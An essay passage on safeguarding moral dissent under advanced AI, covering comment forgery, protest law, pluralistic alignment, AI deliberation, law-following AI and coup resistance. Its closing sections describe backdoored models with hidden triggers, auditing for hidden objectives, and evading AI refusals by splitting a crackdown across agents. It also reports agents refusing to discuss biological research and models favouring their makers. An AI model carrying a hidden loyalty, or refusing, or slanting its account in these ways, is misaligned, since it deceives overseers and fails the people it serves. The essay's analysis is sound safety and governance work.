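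Forgery doesn't require AI, either. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a US pension rule and found that they used five templates and that some were signed with dead people's names, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Raw Story's *MAGA fan caught running a massive — and 'clearly fraudulent' — anti-trans bot campaign* (2026) summarizes a report in *The Advocate* from the same month about a wave of fraudulent comments supporting restrictions on gun ownership by transgender people. Transgender people are too few to match a forger's numbers with genuine letters.

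Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on the US government's comment website without writing extra letters. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many others they represented, and added whatever number they typed to the official total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a proposal with 310 comments, and the count passed a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had about 165,000.

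The best protection is to make the number of comments matter less. American agencies have to respond to significant arguments in the comments they receive, but Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many people agree. In principle, one well-argued letter from a minority therefore counts for more than a million copies of a poorly argued one. Elected boards are harder to protect because their members care how many voters are angry.

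Where the number of signatures does matter, as in the scheme above, personhood credentials could confirm that each signature came from a different person without revealing names. Without credentials, officials can contact a random sample of signers. If a tenth of the names are forged, checking 50 gives a 99.5% chance of finding at least one forgery, provided that people reply. But frightened dissenters may not want to confirm to a government office that they signed.

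AI can also flood an agency with millions of distinct arguments, each of which in theory deserves an answer. Federal rules already drew an average of 1.52 million published comments a year from 2016 to 2025, up from about 46,000 a year in the early 2000s, by Marcum and Paine's count. Officials will probably use AI to sort and summarize the comments. If a summary left out an unpopular argument, it would have the same effect as the gag rule, but far fewer people would notice. Agencies should publish every comment they receive and let each commenter check whether the summary includes her argument.

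The same technology could help small groups, which can't attend every hearing. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built AI agents that interview people and then represent them in a discussion. In 5,947 simulated discussions about how to divide a budget, agents had more influence if their clients told them to write at length, to be less cooperative or to state exact figures. Agents based on Claude also had more influence than those based on four other models. A minority with worse advice on how to instruct its agents, or with a weaker model, would therefore have less influence.

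Anthis and colleagues then tried the method with 746 people. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. An agent may still fail a dissenter when she most needs it. In the simulations, 53 discussions ended because models refused to discuss biological research. In an earlier test, the agents wrote policy statements and agreed so quickly that each discussion stopped at the first opportunity. Agents for a moral minority should be able to record a dissent and refuse to sign a statement.

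### What the right to protest covers

A crowd is much harder to fake than a letter. Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly. Governments may restrict it only by law and only where necessary in a democratic society. The permitted grounds, which include public morals, are nearly the same as those for restricting the right to leave a country.

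A majority could use the exception for morals against any moral dissenter, which could defeat the article's purpose. The UN Human Rights Committee reads this exception narrowly in General Comment 37, its 2020 interpretation of the article. It accepts restrictions on moral grounds only in exceptional cases, and never when the morals come from a single social, philosophical or religious tradition. The Committee also treats protests as peaceful even if they block traffic, and expects governments to let protesters gather, as far as possible, where their target audience can see and hear them. These positions support the kind of disruption that Anderson thinks moral learning needs.

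Under the comment, protesters may also generally cover their faces, and they keep a right to privacy in public places, which face recognition can violate. Police must never use weapons that can kill protesters without meaningful human control. But the committee can't enforce its interpretation, and neither Britain nor the United States lets individuals complain to it. Article 21 also doesn't require anyone to respond to a protest.

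### Face recognition in the crowd

The EU has the strictest general rules. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from identifying people by their faces in public in real time, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. Each use normally needs approval from a judge or an independent authority. The act has looser rules for searching recordings afterward, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027.

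A government can get around limits of this kind by banning the protest, so that everyone who attends becomes a suspect. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police prohibit Pride marches and use face recognition to identify and fine people who took part. Budapest's march that June drew far more people than usual, and police later announced that they would not pursue those who had attended. The size of the crowd protected them, which would not have happened for a protest by twenty members of an unknown sect.

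Britain has no statute specifically governing police use of face recognition. Ed Bridges sued South Wales Police after the force used the technology at a protest he attended outside an arms fair. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of it unlawful because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Police kept using it under revised policies, and in December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offense of hiding one's identity at a protest in an area that police had designated.

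The United States has left most regulation of police face recognition to states and cities, some of which restrict its use. Six federal agencies told congressional auditors that they had used face recognition on images from the unrest and protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, but a government with cameras above a march can use face recognition to compile its own list without the organizers' cooperation.

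A useful rule would forbid police to identify anyone at an assembly unless a judge agreed that that person had probably committed a serious crime there. Attending a banned protest shouldn't count as a serious crime. Police should also have to delete any footage of the assembly within days, because a later government may be less tolerant than the current one.

### When officials don't need the protesters

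Protest has worked partly because governments needed both the protesters and the people sent to disperse them. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute much of the difference to the larger crowds in nonviolent campaigns, which could disrupt the economy and persuade soldiers to change sides. All of those governments depended on human workers and soldiers, so the figures may be a poor guide to how well protest will work after advanced AI.

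Suppose a concession would hurt officials as much as five days of a strike. They do better to concede if they expect the strike to last longer than that. If machines replace 99% of the lost work, each day of the strike does one hundredth of the harm, and officials can hold out for 500 days before it hurts them as much as conceding. Using machines as police would also remove the chance that officers might sympathize with the strikers, unless designers built the machines to refuse unlawful orders.

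Protesters could still persuade onlookers, and they would keep their votes for as long as elections mattered. To replace the rest of their leverage, a constitution could make officials depend on the public by law. For example, after the revolution of 1688, England's Parliament authorized military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king had to keep summoning Parliament to maintain his army. The legal authority to operate police robots could similarly expire every year unless a new citizens' assembly renewed it after hearing from people who had protested.

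Juries offer another form of artificial dependence. In 1670 London's authorities charged William Penn with unlawful assembly for preaching in the street after soldiers had closed a Quaker meeting house. The jurors refused to convict him, even after the judge locked them up without food. A higher court then ruled that judges couldn't punish jurors for their verdict. If only a unanimous jury can convict protesters, one sympathetic juror can prevent a conviction. A jury of twelve has a 72% chance of including at least one sympathizer if a tenth of the public sympathizes, and an 11% chance if only 1% does. People who dislike a cause may still defend the right to march for it, as northern congressmen came to defend the right to petition.

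In all these cases, it matters what happens when no one acts. Under the gag rule, a petition was shelved unless a majority acted to take it up. A designer can reverse that default. If a minister misses the deadline for a reply, the petition goes straight to a public hearing and part of the ministry's budget stays frozen until she answers. The penalty has to be modest, because if any small group could suspend any law, some would use the power for extortion and the majority would soon abolish it. Automatic suspension makes more sense for laws that restrict dissent itself, such as a ban on a march.

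### Who has to listen

A right to an answer requires officials to read petitions and reply, and someone else to act if they don't. Replying takes some time and causes some embarrassment, while a real concession may lose officials votes or allies. The US House's gag rule on antislavery petitions lasted eight years because the majority that violated the right to petition also controlled the only procedure for restoring it. A designer should therefore give enforcement to a body that the officials don't control, such as a court that can order a hearing or a treasury that must withhold funds.

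These designs are best suited to a leading state with working internal checks. Judges there can order the government to answer a petition, juries can refuse to convict protesters, and voters can punish a minister who ignores the judges and juries. In a world of many rival powers, foreign governments can publicize a protest and embarrass the government that crushed it, but they can't answer a petition on that government's behalf. Dissenters in that world may gain more by leaving their country.

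A group with unchecked power might still keep a petition office, because rulers can learn from complaints which officials are corrupt and where people are unhappy. China has a large petition system, but local officials have often detained people on their way to use it, since complaints can damage the officials' careers. Cheap surveillance weakens the motive to keep such an office, because rulers who can read everyone's messages don't need petitions to find out what is wrong. If they don't need people's work either, they can allow daily protests and ignore them. Under AI systems that no human controls, petitions would have an effect only if those systems already gave weight to what people ask for.

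## Requiring pluralism of AI systems and of those who govern them

A minister who has to answer a petition may read only an AI system's summary of it, and her voters may get most of their moral arguments from the same system. The case against the slave trade reached the public by many routes. If nearly everyone relied on a few AI models for such arguments, a single update by one company could weaken the version of an argument that much of the public hears.

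A designer can require three kinds of pluralism. Varied output means that a model presents or adopts differing moral views. Shared control means that the groups a model affects help decide how it behaves. Independent supply means that people can choose among models from companies that don't share owners, data or methods. A company can easily provide varied output without the other two. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that a model can give many answers while its makers keep every decision about categories, evidence and revision to themselves.

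### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means training and governing AI so that it serves people with differing values rather than catering to one averaged view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three forms of it. We can compare them by imagining a model that serves the British public of 1785, assuming that 80% accept the slave trade, 19% want to regulate it and 1% want to abolish it.

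| Form | What the model does | What abolitionists get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Shows every reasonable view | A mention, if abolition counts as reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Faithfully adopts a view the user chooses | A capable advocate, once somebody asks for one |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each view as often as the population holds it | One answer in a hundred |

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public accepts at a given time. Moral dissenters' views usually start outside that window, so a model could fully meet this standard without mentioning them. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting survey results, but a model that met it would express a view held by 1 person in 10,000 in one answer out of 10,000.

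Steerable pluralism is probably the most valuable form for a small minority, because its members can get help with their arguments, however unpopular. But it does little to spread those arguments. People won't ask for a view they have never heard of, and someone whose assistant always adopts his outlook may never encounter a dissenting one. A designer should therefore ask for both steerability and a range of views wider than the public currently finds acceptable.

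*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that collects answers from models trained on different communities and uses another model to merge them. Whoever controls the merging model can drop a community's contribution. The paper's own method is to train one small model to give several perspectives, which removes the merging step but leaves a single developer in charge of every perspective.

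### How a minority view disappears in training

Companies commonly train a model by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. They fit a reward score to these choices, then adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. If raters prefer A by 90 to 10, the gap between the rewards is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then makes the model give each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). The number β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting behavior, and a smaller β lets it pursue reward harder.

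| β | Share of answers giving B, from an even start | Share giving B, from a 90–10 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.25 | 0.015% | 0.002% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, then with β at 1 it gives A 90% of the time, exactly matching the raters. With β at 0.5 and the same raters, it gives A 98.8% of the time. The text a model first learns from probably favors the majority too, and in that case even a β of 1 nearly eliminates B. So learning from preferences doesn't have to erase a minority, but developers choose β to get good answers in general, and the minority's share is a side effect of that choice.

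Majority voting among raters can remove minority preferences from the data before training begins. Suppose 10% of raters prefer answer B to answer A, five raters judge each pair, and the company keeps only the winning answer. B then wins fewer than 1% of the comparisons. Fazelpour and Fleisher connect this practice to systems that wrongly flagged African American English as toxic and failed to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech, since it discards the judgments of the raters who best understand such language.

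Mushkani describes a project that started much more carefully, with 30 community organizations helping over two years to define what makes a public space inclusive. Participants proposed 634 concepts, workshops reduced these to six criteria, and raters made 37,710 image comparisons. The training method then used majority votes to turn those judgments into simple preferences, although raters had often marked a pair as neutral. The trained model did better than the original in tests, even though training had discarded some of the information in the raters' judgments.

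A developer could train a separate reward for each group or criterion. It should at least keep the original votes so that a later developer can retrain a model on them, because a file of majority labels doesn't show whether 10% of raters disagreed. Not every minority answer deserves protection. If 10% of raters get a sum wrong, training should remove their answer. The formula can't distinguish an arithmetic mistake from an early objection to slavery, so people have to decide which questions to treat differently.

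### How alike the models are

Having many AI suppliers would do little to protect minority moral dissent if their models all had the same opinions. In the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that different companies' models often gave very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

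There is less direct evidence about models' moral choices than about their metaphors. The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics, Then Asked the Same Question Four More Times* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, reports that 22 models had to make twelve ethical choices without hedging. The models were nearly unanimous on some choices, and follow-up checks ruled out the order of the options as the cause. Other answers changed when the site repeated the question. Forced choices probably exaggerate agreement, because a model that would normally explain both sides has to pick one.

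Agreement among AI models is harmless where nearly all people agree, so a better test of pluralism compares models with people. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues did this in 2025 with 15,000 participants in five countries and found that the participants' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Anthis and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such models reflect a narrow set of human values.

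Zhang's team also found a flaw in how companies collect preferences. The answers that raters compare usually come from one model, so they tend to express similar values, and a rater with other values has no answer that reflects them. The team prompted a model to write deliberately varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way. An earlier dataset, PRISM, covers more countries (75) but fewer people (1,500), and links participants' backgrounds to their ratings in about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Both datasets let a developer check whose preferences a model serves, but a view held by 1 person in 10,000 would probably have no supporters in PRISM and one or two in the larger dataset.

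Having several AI companies protects minority views better when the companies don't all leave out the same ones. Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance of leaving out a particular view. If their omissions are independent, all five leave it out only 0.03% of the time. If their models train on the same text and on one another's outputs, the figure could be close to 20%. Counting companies would not reveal this difference, so a competition authority should also compare their models' outputs.

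### AI that runs the discussion

AI can also help people argue with one another. The best-known experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A model drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Members then criticize that statement and the system revises it. In tests with 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

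Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements incorporated dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. This improves on majority voting, but a statement of common ground leaves little room for the claim that the majority is wrong. A lone abolitionist in a group of merchants might only get a sentence about conditions on slave ships, much as Dundas's "gradually" let the Commons condemn the trade without stopping it. Participants also tended to move toward a shared view, which helps when setting a budget but could lead a moral minority to give up its dissent.

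Another method, generative social choice, produces a list of statements instead of one. It aims to include a statement for any group that agrees on one and is large enough, which for a list of ten means about a tenth of the participants. A group of 1 in 10,000 would need a list of 10,000 statements, so a right to attach its own statement would serve it better.

Agents that represent individual people could preserve more disagreement. In Anthis and colleagues' budget study of 746 people, average satisfaction was 7.6 out of ten for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for giving views to a single AI system. On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part in person. They closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and most participants worried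 that people would manipulate such a process.

Averaging their measure of agreement between two budgets can also hide a dissenter's low score. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the budgets, in percentage points. Suppose four people want to split the money equally between two projects and a fifth wants all of it for a third project. If the group gives the fifth person's project her proportional 20%, the four score 80 each and she scores 20, for an average of 68. If the group gives her project nothing, the four score 100 each and she scores 0, but the average rises to 80. Anyone who improves such a system by raising average satisfaction could therefore train it to ignore minorities. Evaluators should report the lowest scores as well.

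The agents may not keep the positions they are assigned. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which agents assigned different political views drifted toward the underlying model's leanings as they debated. They also cite a 2025 study in which groups of interacting agents developed biases that none had shown alone. A minority should therefore be able to choose which model represents it and to compare the agent's last message with its first to check for drift.

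### Giving affected groups a share of control

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organizers trained a model on the rules that drew broad agreement, and it showed less social bias than a comparable model while performing about as well. Participants had real influence over the model's behavior, but the organizers left out rules that divided them, and a moral minority's proposals are likely to be among those.

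Mushkani suggests treating agreement as provisional. Developers would record who disagreed and why, explain how they combined people's judgments, and specify in advance what would make them reconsider. If they excluded a view as harmful, they would name the excluded claim, give reasons, say who decided, and allow an appeal. Mushkani also distinguishes being consulted from having power, such as a right to pause a release or require an answer from a named official. The framework is based on three urban case studies and 11 interviews, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

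A usable trigger for review needs a numerical threshold. For example, a developer might have to review a default answer if raters from any affected group reject it twice as often as other raters do, or if 1,000 people sign an objection. The signatures matter because many moral minorities are too small to show up in a sample of raters. A fixed review every two years would help those who can't complain, such as future digital minds, provided somebody has a duty to argue for them.

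The AI Pluralism Index is meant to measure how much companies share control. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) scores organizations from 0 to 1 on participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability, then averages the four scores. Only public evidence counts. For example, a consultation earns credit only if the company has published its decision and either carried it out or explained its refusal.

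In the pilot, OpenAI came first with 0.32 and Anthropic second with 0.20. These scores average only the indicators with evidence, about 40% for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If the gaps are spread evenly, counting missing evidence as zero would reduce the scores to roughly 0.13 and 0.06. Giving it full credit would raise them to about 0.73 and 0.78, which would put Anthropic ahead. We can therefore learn very little from the ranking, but the low coverage is informative, because a minority can't use a procedure it can't find. Mushkani also warns that companies could publish documents without changing their practices. The index is more useful as a checklist for governments buying AI, who can demand the missing evidence before they sign a contract.

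### What developers and governments require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Under the October 29, 2026 version, a model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise be objective, and it shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Users and developers can change most defaults. OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). This is a useful rule against lock-in, but OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

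Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that asks Claude to be even-handed and to lean toward balanced information on political questions. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic wants Claude's conduct to seem sensible to people from many ethical traditions. According to *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, the constitution also tells Claude that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving", which leaves room for a view that almost nobody holds yet. But a critique in Lawfare points out that the constitution's core values, such as personal autonomy and privacy, are those of rich Western democracies. A religious community that puts obedience first might never find Claude neutral, even if it finds Claude polite.

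Governments have also made rules about the values AI models express. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order allows a model to express an ideological judgment if the user asks for one or can readily see that the developer built it in. A company that breaks the resulting contract terms may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and it does not present this requirement as neutral.

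| Rule | On contested moral questions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Objective unless asked to take a side | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution | Balanced, with room for judgment | Anthropic |
| US purchasing order | Neutral unless the user asks or can see the slant | The president |
| Chinese rules | Must follow official values | The Chinese government |

None of the four gives affected groups a vote. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to the constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult.

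### Neutrality that favors one side

A neutrality rule gives power to whoever decides what counts as neutral. Trump's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so a company that wanted federal contracts had a reason to make its models more cautious about one side's ideas. A later president could name a different dogma. Supporters of the order can reply that developers had already built their own politics into models without telling anyone, and that a rule making them disclose such choices would be an improvement. A disclosure rule is easier to defend than a neutrality rule because an official can check whether a company has complied without judging the opinions it discloses.

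Even an honest attempt at balance needs a list of the sides. In late 2025 Anthropic tested even-handedness by asking models for the same help from opposing political positions and comparing the replies. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic also wanted Claude to describe opposing views well enough to satisfy the people who hold them. These are good standards for disputes between two large parties, but like Community Notes, they do little for a view neither side holds, such as abolition in 1780.

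Somebody also has to decide which moral questions are still open. Giving slavery's defenders equal time today would serve nobody well, but a model that treated the slaughter of chickens as a settled matter might repeat the mistake of people in 1780 who thought the morality of slavery was settled. A reasonable rule would require developers to publish the moral questions they treat as settled and let a small minority petition to reopen one. If the petition succeeded, the model would have to state the minority's best argument whenever someone asked about the subject, though it wouldn't have to call the two sides equally strong.

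### Many answers from one controller

Varied output can make central control harder to notice, because users who can choose among a hundred viewpoints may not realize that someone else selected them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet the company writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users give instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Some limits are necessary, and publishing them is much better than hiding them.

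Testing a model's answers may not reveal the problem. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI in organizational decisions, found that in one area models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the organization's own way of deciding. Similarly, a company's model might describe twelve positions on abortion very well and still quietly discourage people from joining a campaign to regulate the company.

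There is some evidence of that kind of bias. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an evidence review written by ChatGPT-6.2, cites an audit in which models from four of seven companies described controversies about their own makers more favorably than similar controversies about others. Auditors should therefore concentrate on questions where the controller has something to lose. They should compare the help a model gives with a petition against the developer or the government to the help it gives with a petition about parking.

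### Who has to allow the variety

Varied output is the easiest requirement to meet. A developer has to collect more diverse preferences and accept that some users will see views they hate. Shared control is harder because the company must let outsiders delay a release or reject a rule. If it refuses, it currently risks little more than a poor score on an index. Government purchasing could change that, since a company might accept outside review to win a large contract.

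When many AI models compete, a dissenter may find a foreign one that discusses what her own government wants to suppress, especially if it is open-weight and she can run it herself. But if every model followed its own government's values, models would differ between countries but very little within them. The dissenter also has to reach her neighbors, who may all use the government-approved model.

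A leading state with working internal checks has the best chance of achieving shared control. Its legislature can require companies to keep raters' votes and publish their rules, and its courts can hear appeals from excluded groups. In the United States, companies might argue that a law dictating what their models say violates their freedom of speech. Rules about disclosure and public contracts would probably be legally safer than a general duty to present every view. The state should also buy from several suppliers whose models measurably differ, because if every ministry used the same model, that model would read every petition.

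A group with unchecked control of AI models could suppress dissent just by editing the models' rules. It might keep lively debate about religion, diet and art, which would do it no harm and make its power look mild, while removing any argument that threatened its position. Few users could prove that anything had changed. Libraries in several countries should therefore keep dated copies of models and their published rules while companies are still willing to hand them over. If no human controls the models, people could still use the copies to see what had changed, but nobody would have the power to reverse it.

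## Making the guarantees bind when AI systems enforce them

Dated copies of a model can show that someone changed its rules, but they can't stop the changed model from arresting people. Until now, the last protection against such arrests has been that people had to carry them out. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and the lawmakers who got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

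*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing with AI, claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders. The record is more mixed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing and went to prison, but other commanders obeyed.

A ruler still can't be sure how many people will refuse orders. If a crackdown needs fifty units, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 92% chance that at least one refuses. If fifty copies of one AI model do the job instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal falls to about 5%. But this uniformity could also help dissenters, since a model built to refuse would do so everywhere at once.

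### AI that puts the law before its owner

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed proposal for such a model. It proposes that AI agents in government stay loyal to the officials they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The alternative is what the paper calls an AI henchman. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, a henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its owner too much.

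Human officials also weigh consequences, but some of these fall on the officials themselves, such as prison, lawsuits or disgrace. An AI agent faces none of them. In an example from *Law-Following AI*, a prisoner insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine he needs to keep his sight. Today the prisoner could sue a human warden, but if the warden were an AI, he might have nobody to sue, because the US law that allows such suits covers only "persons" and the state may be immune. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that few participants disputed this weakness, although they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies.

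The remedy is to require an agency to show that an AI agent reliably follows the law before giving it government powers, just as some laws keep people with criminal convictions out of certain jobs. Knowledge of the law is no longer the main obstacle. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 model earned several A+ grades.

Interpreting the law is harder. Suppose the police may clear any gathering that "obstructs a highway". An agent that looks only at the wording might break up a silent vigil that spills a foot into the road, while one that considers the law's purpose would leave it alone. Somebody has to choose which approach every police robot in the country will follow. An agent could instead predict what a court would decide, which works well if the courts are independent. But if a ruler has replaced the judges, the agent will correctly predict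 that they will side with him and act on that prediction.

Requiring AI to follow the law could also hurt dissenters if the requirement applied to their own assistants. In 1850 such an assistant would have refused to help a family hide someone escaping slavery, because the Fugitive Slave Act made that a crime. *Law-Following AI* makes its strongest case for government AI agents and leaves other uses open. Designers should therefore bind the state's agents to the law much more tightly than citizens' agents.

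### Refusing orders that are legal

In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. An AI system that only followed the law would have had little reason to refuse the orders that came afterward. Dissenters therefore need AI systems to refuse some orders even when current law allows them.

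Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules in their study of AI-enabled coups. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) summarizes their remedies: models that refuse to help with a coup, thorough testing, and security strong enough to constrain even a company's senior executives.

Developers have adopted some of this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. However, the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialized ones with different rules. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required models to comply with applicable laws and ruled out using models for persecution or mass surveillance.

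A ruler can get around such rules by dividing the work among AI agents. One agent matches faces in a crowd, another looks up addresses and a third plans police shifts, and no single task is recognizable as part of a crackdown. Rules work better against acts that are recognizable on their own, such as naming everyone at a peaceful march or locking legislators out of their chamber.

Emergencies are also difficult. Yoon said he was protecting the country from "anti-state forces". A model that believed every such claim would be useless as a safeguard, but one that believed none might refuse to stop a real insurrection. O'Keefe and colleagues note a similar problem in war, where a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire can endanger the soldiers relying on it. Ideally, the model wouldn't have to decide alone who was telling the truth.

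### Several keys and several suppliers

Requiring several officials to approve a coercive act could relieve the model of that decision. A police drone could be designed to start only if three of five people had signed the operation with cryptographic keys. The five might be a commander, a judge, an ombudsman, and one legislator each from the government and the opposition. The table assumes that each has an independent 20% chance of being under the ruler's control and a 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency.

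| Signatures needed | Chance the ruler controls enough keys | Chance a justified operation can't start |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 20% | 10% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five officials is better on both counts than requiring it from one. But if the ruler appoints all five, their loyalties aren't independent and most of the advantage disappears. The officials also have to understand what they are approving, which would be difficult if AI planned thousands of operations a day. *Liberty by Design* proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI systems, with humans still in charge, so that they can keep up with an automated executive.

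Davidson and colleagues also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. The chance that at least one has done so is 27%, but the chance that at least two have is only 2.8%. If only one has, the other two could help stop it.

Having three suppliers guards against a treacherous one, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses its orders on principle.

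### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI company can face serious consequences for refusing a government's demands, as Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense showed. Anthropic let the military use Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human control, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A $200 million contract collapsed, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

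On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The government could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

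A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, which doesn't hear appeals from California, found "ample support" for the label. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next steps, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The decision upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

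The Pentagon has a serious argument. Its leaders answer to an elected president and to Congress, while voters can't remove the head of an AI company. A company that can veto surveillance might later veto the defense of an ally. But a promise to stay within the law protects dissenters only as far as the law does. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model constrained only by the law might well help analyze it.

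Even under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could switch to a company willing to do what the first one refused. A supplier's refusal therefore protects dissenters only if its competitors refuse too. Congress could hold all suppliers to the same limits by requiring them in every military and police AI contract. That would also answer the complaint that unelected executives are setting the limits, since legislators would set them instead.

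### Finding a hidden loyalty

Published rules don't help if a model secretly serves someone else. An insider could train it to follow the rules until it receives a signal. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior.

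Auditors can sometimes find such things. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Talking to a model may never be enough to reveal a hidden loyalty, because the signal that triggers it could be something only the plotter can produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Auditors would have to look inside the model or establish who changed it during training. Companies should record every change and require a second person to approve it. These records are especially important when AI systems help to train their successors, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to later models.

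Outside assessors gained closer access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced that four organizations would work inside the company within agreed limits. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such access is much better than testing from outside, but the companies chose to grant it, and an assessor who has examined a public model can't vouch for a classified version.

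### If the ruler rewrites the law or retrains the model

A ruler who can't get an order past these safeguards may try to change them instead.

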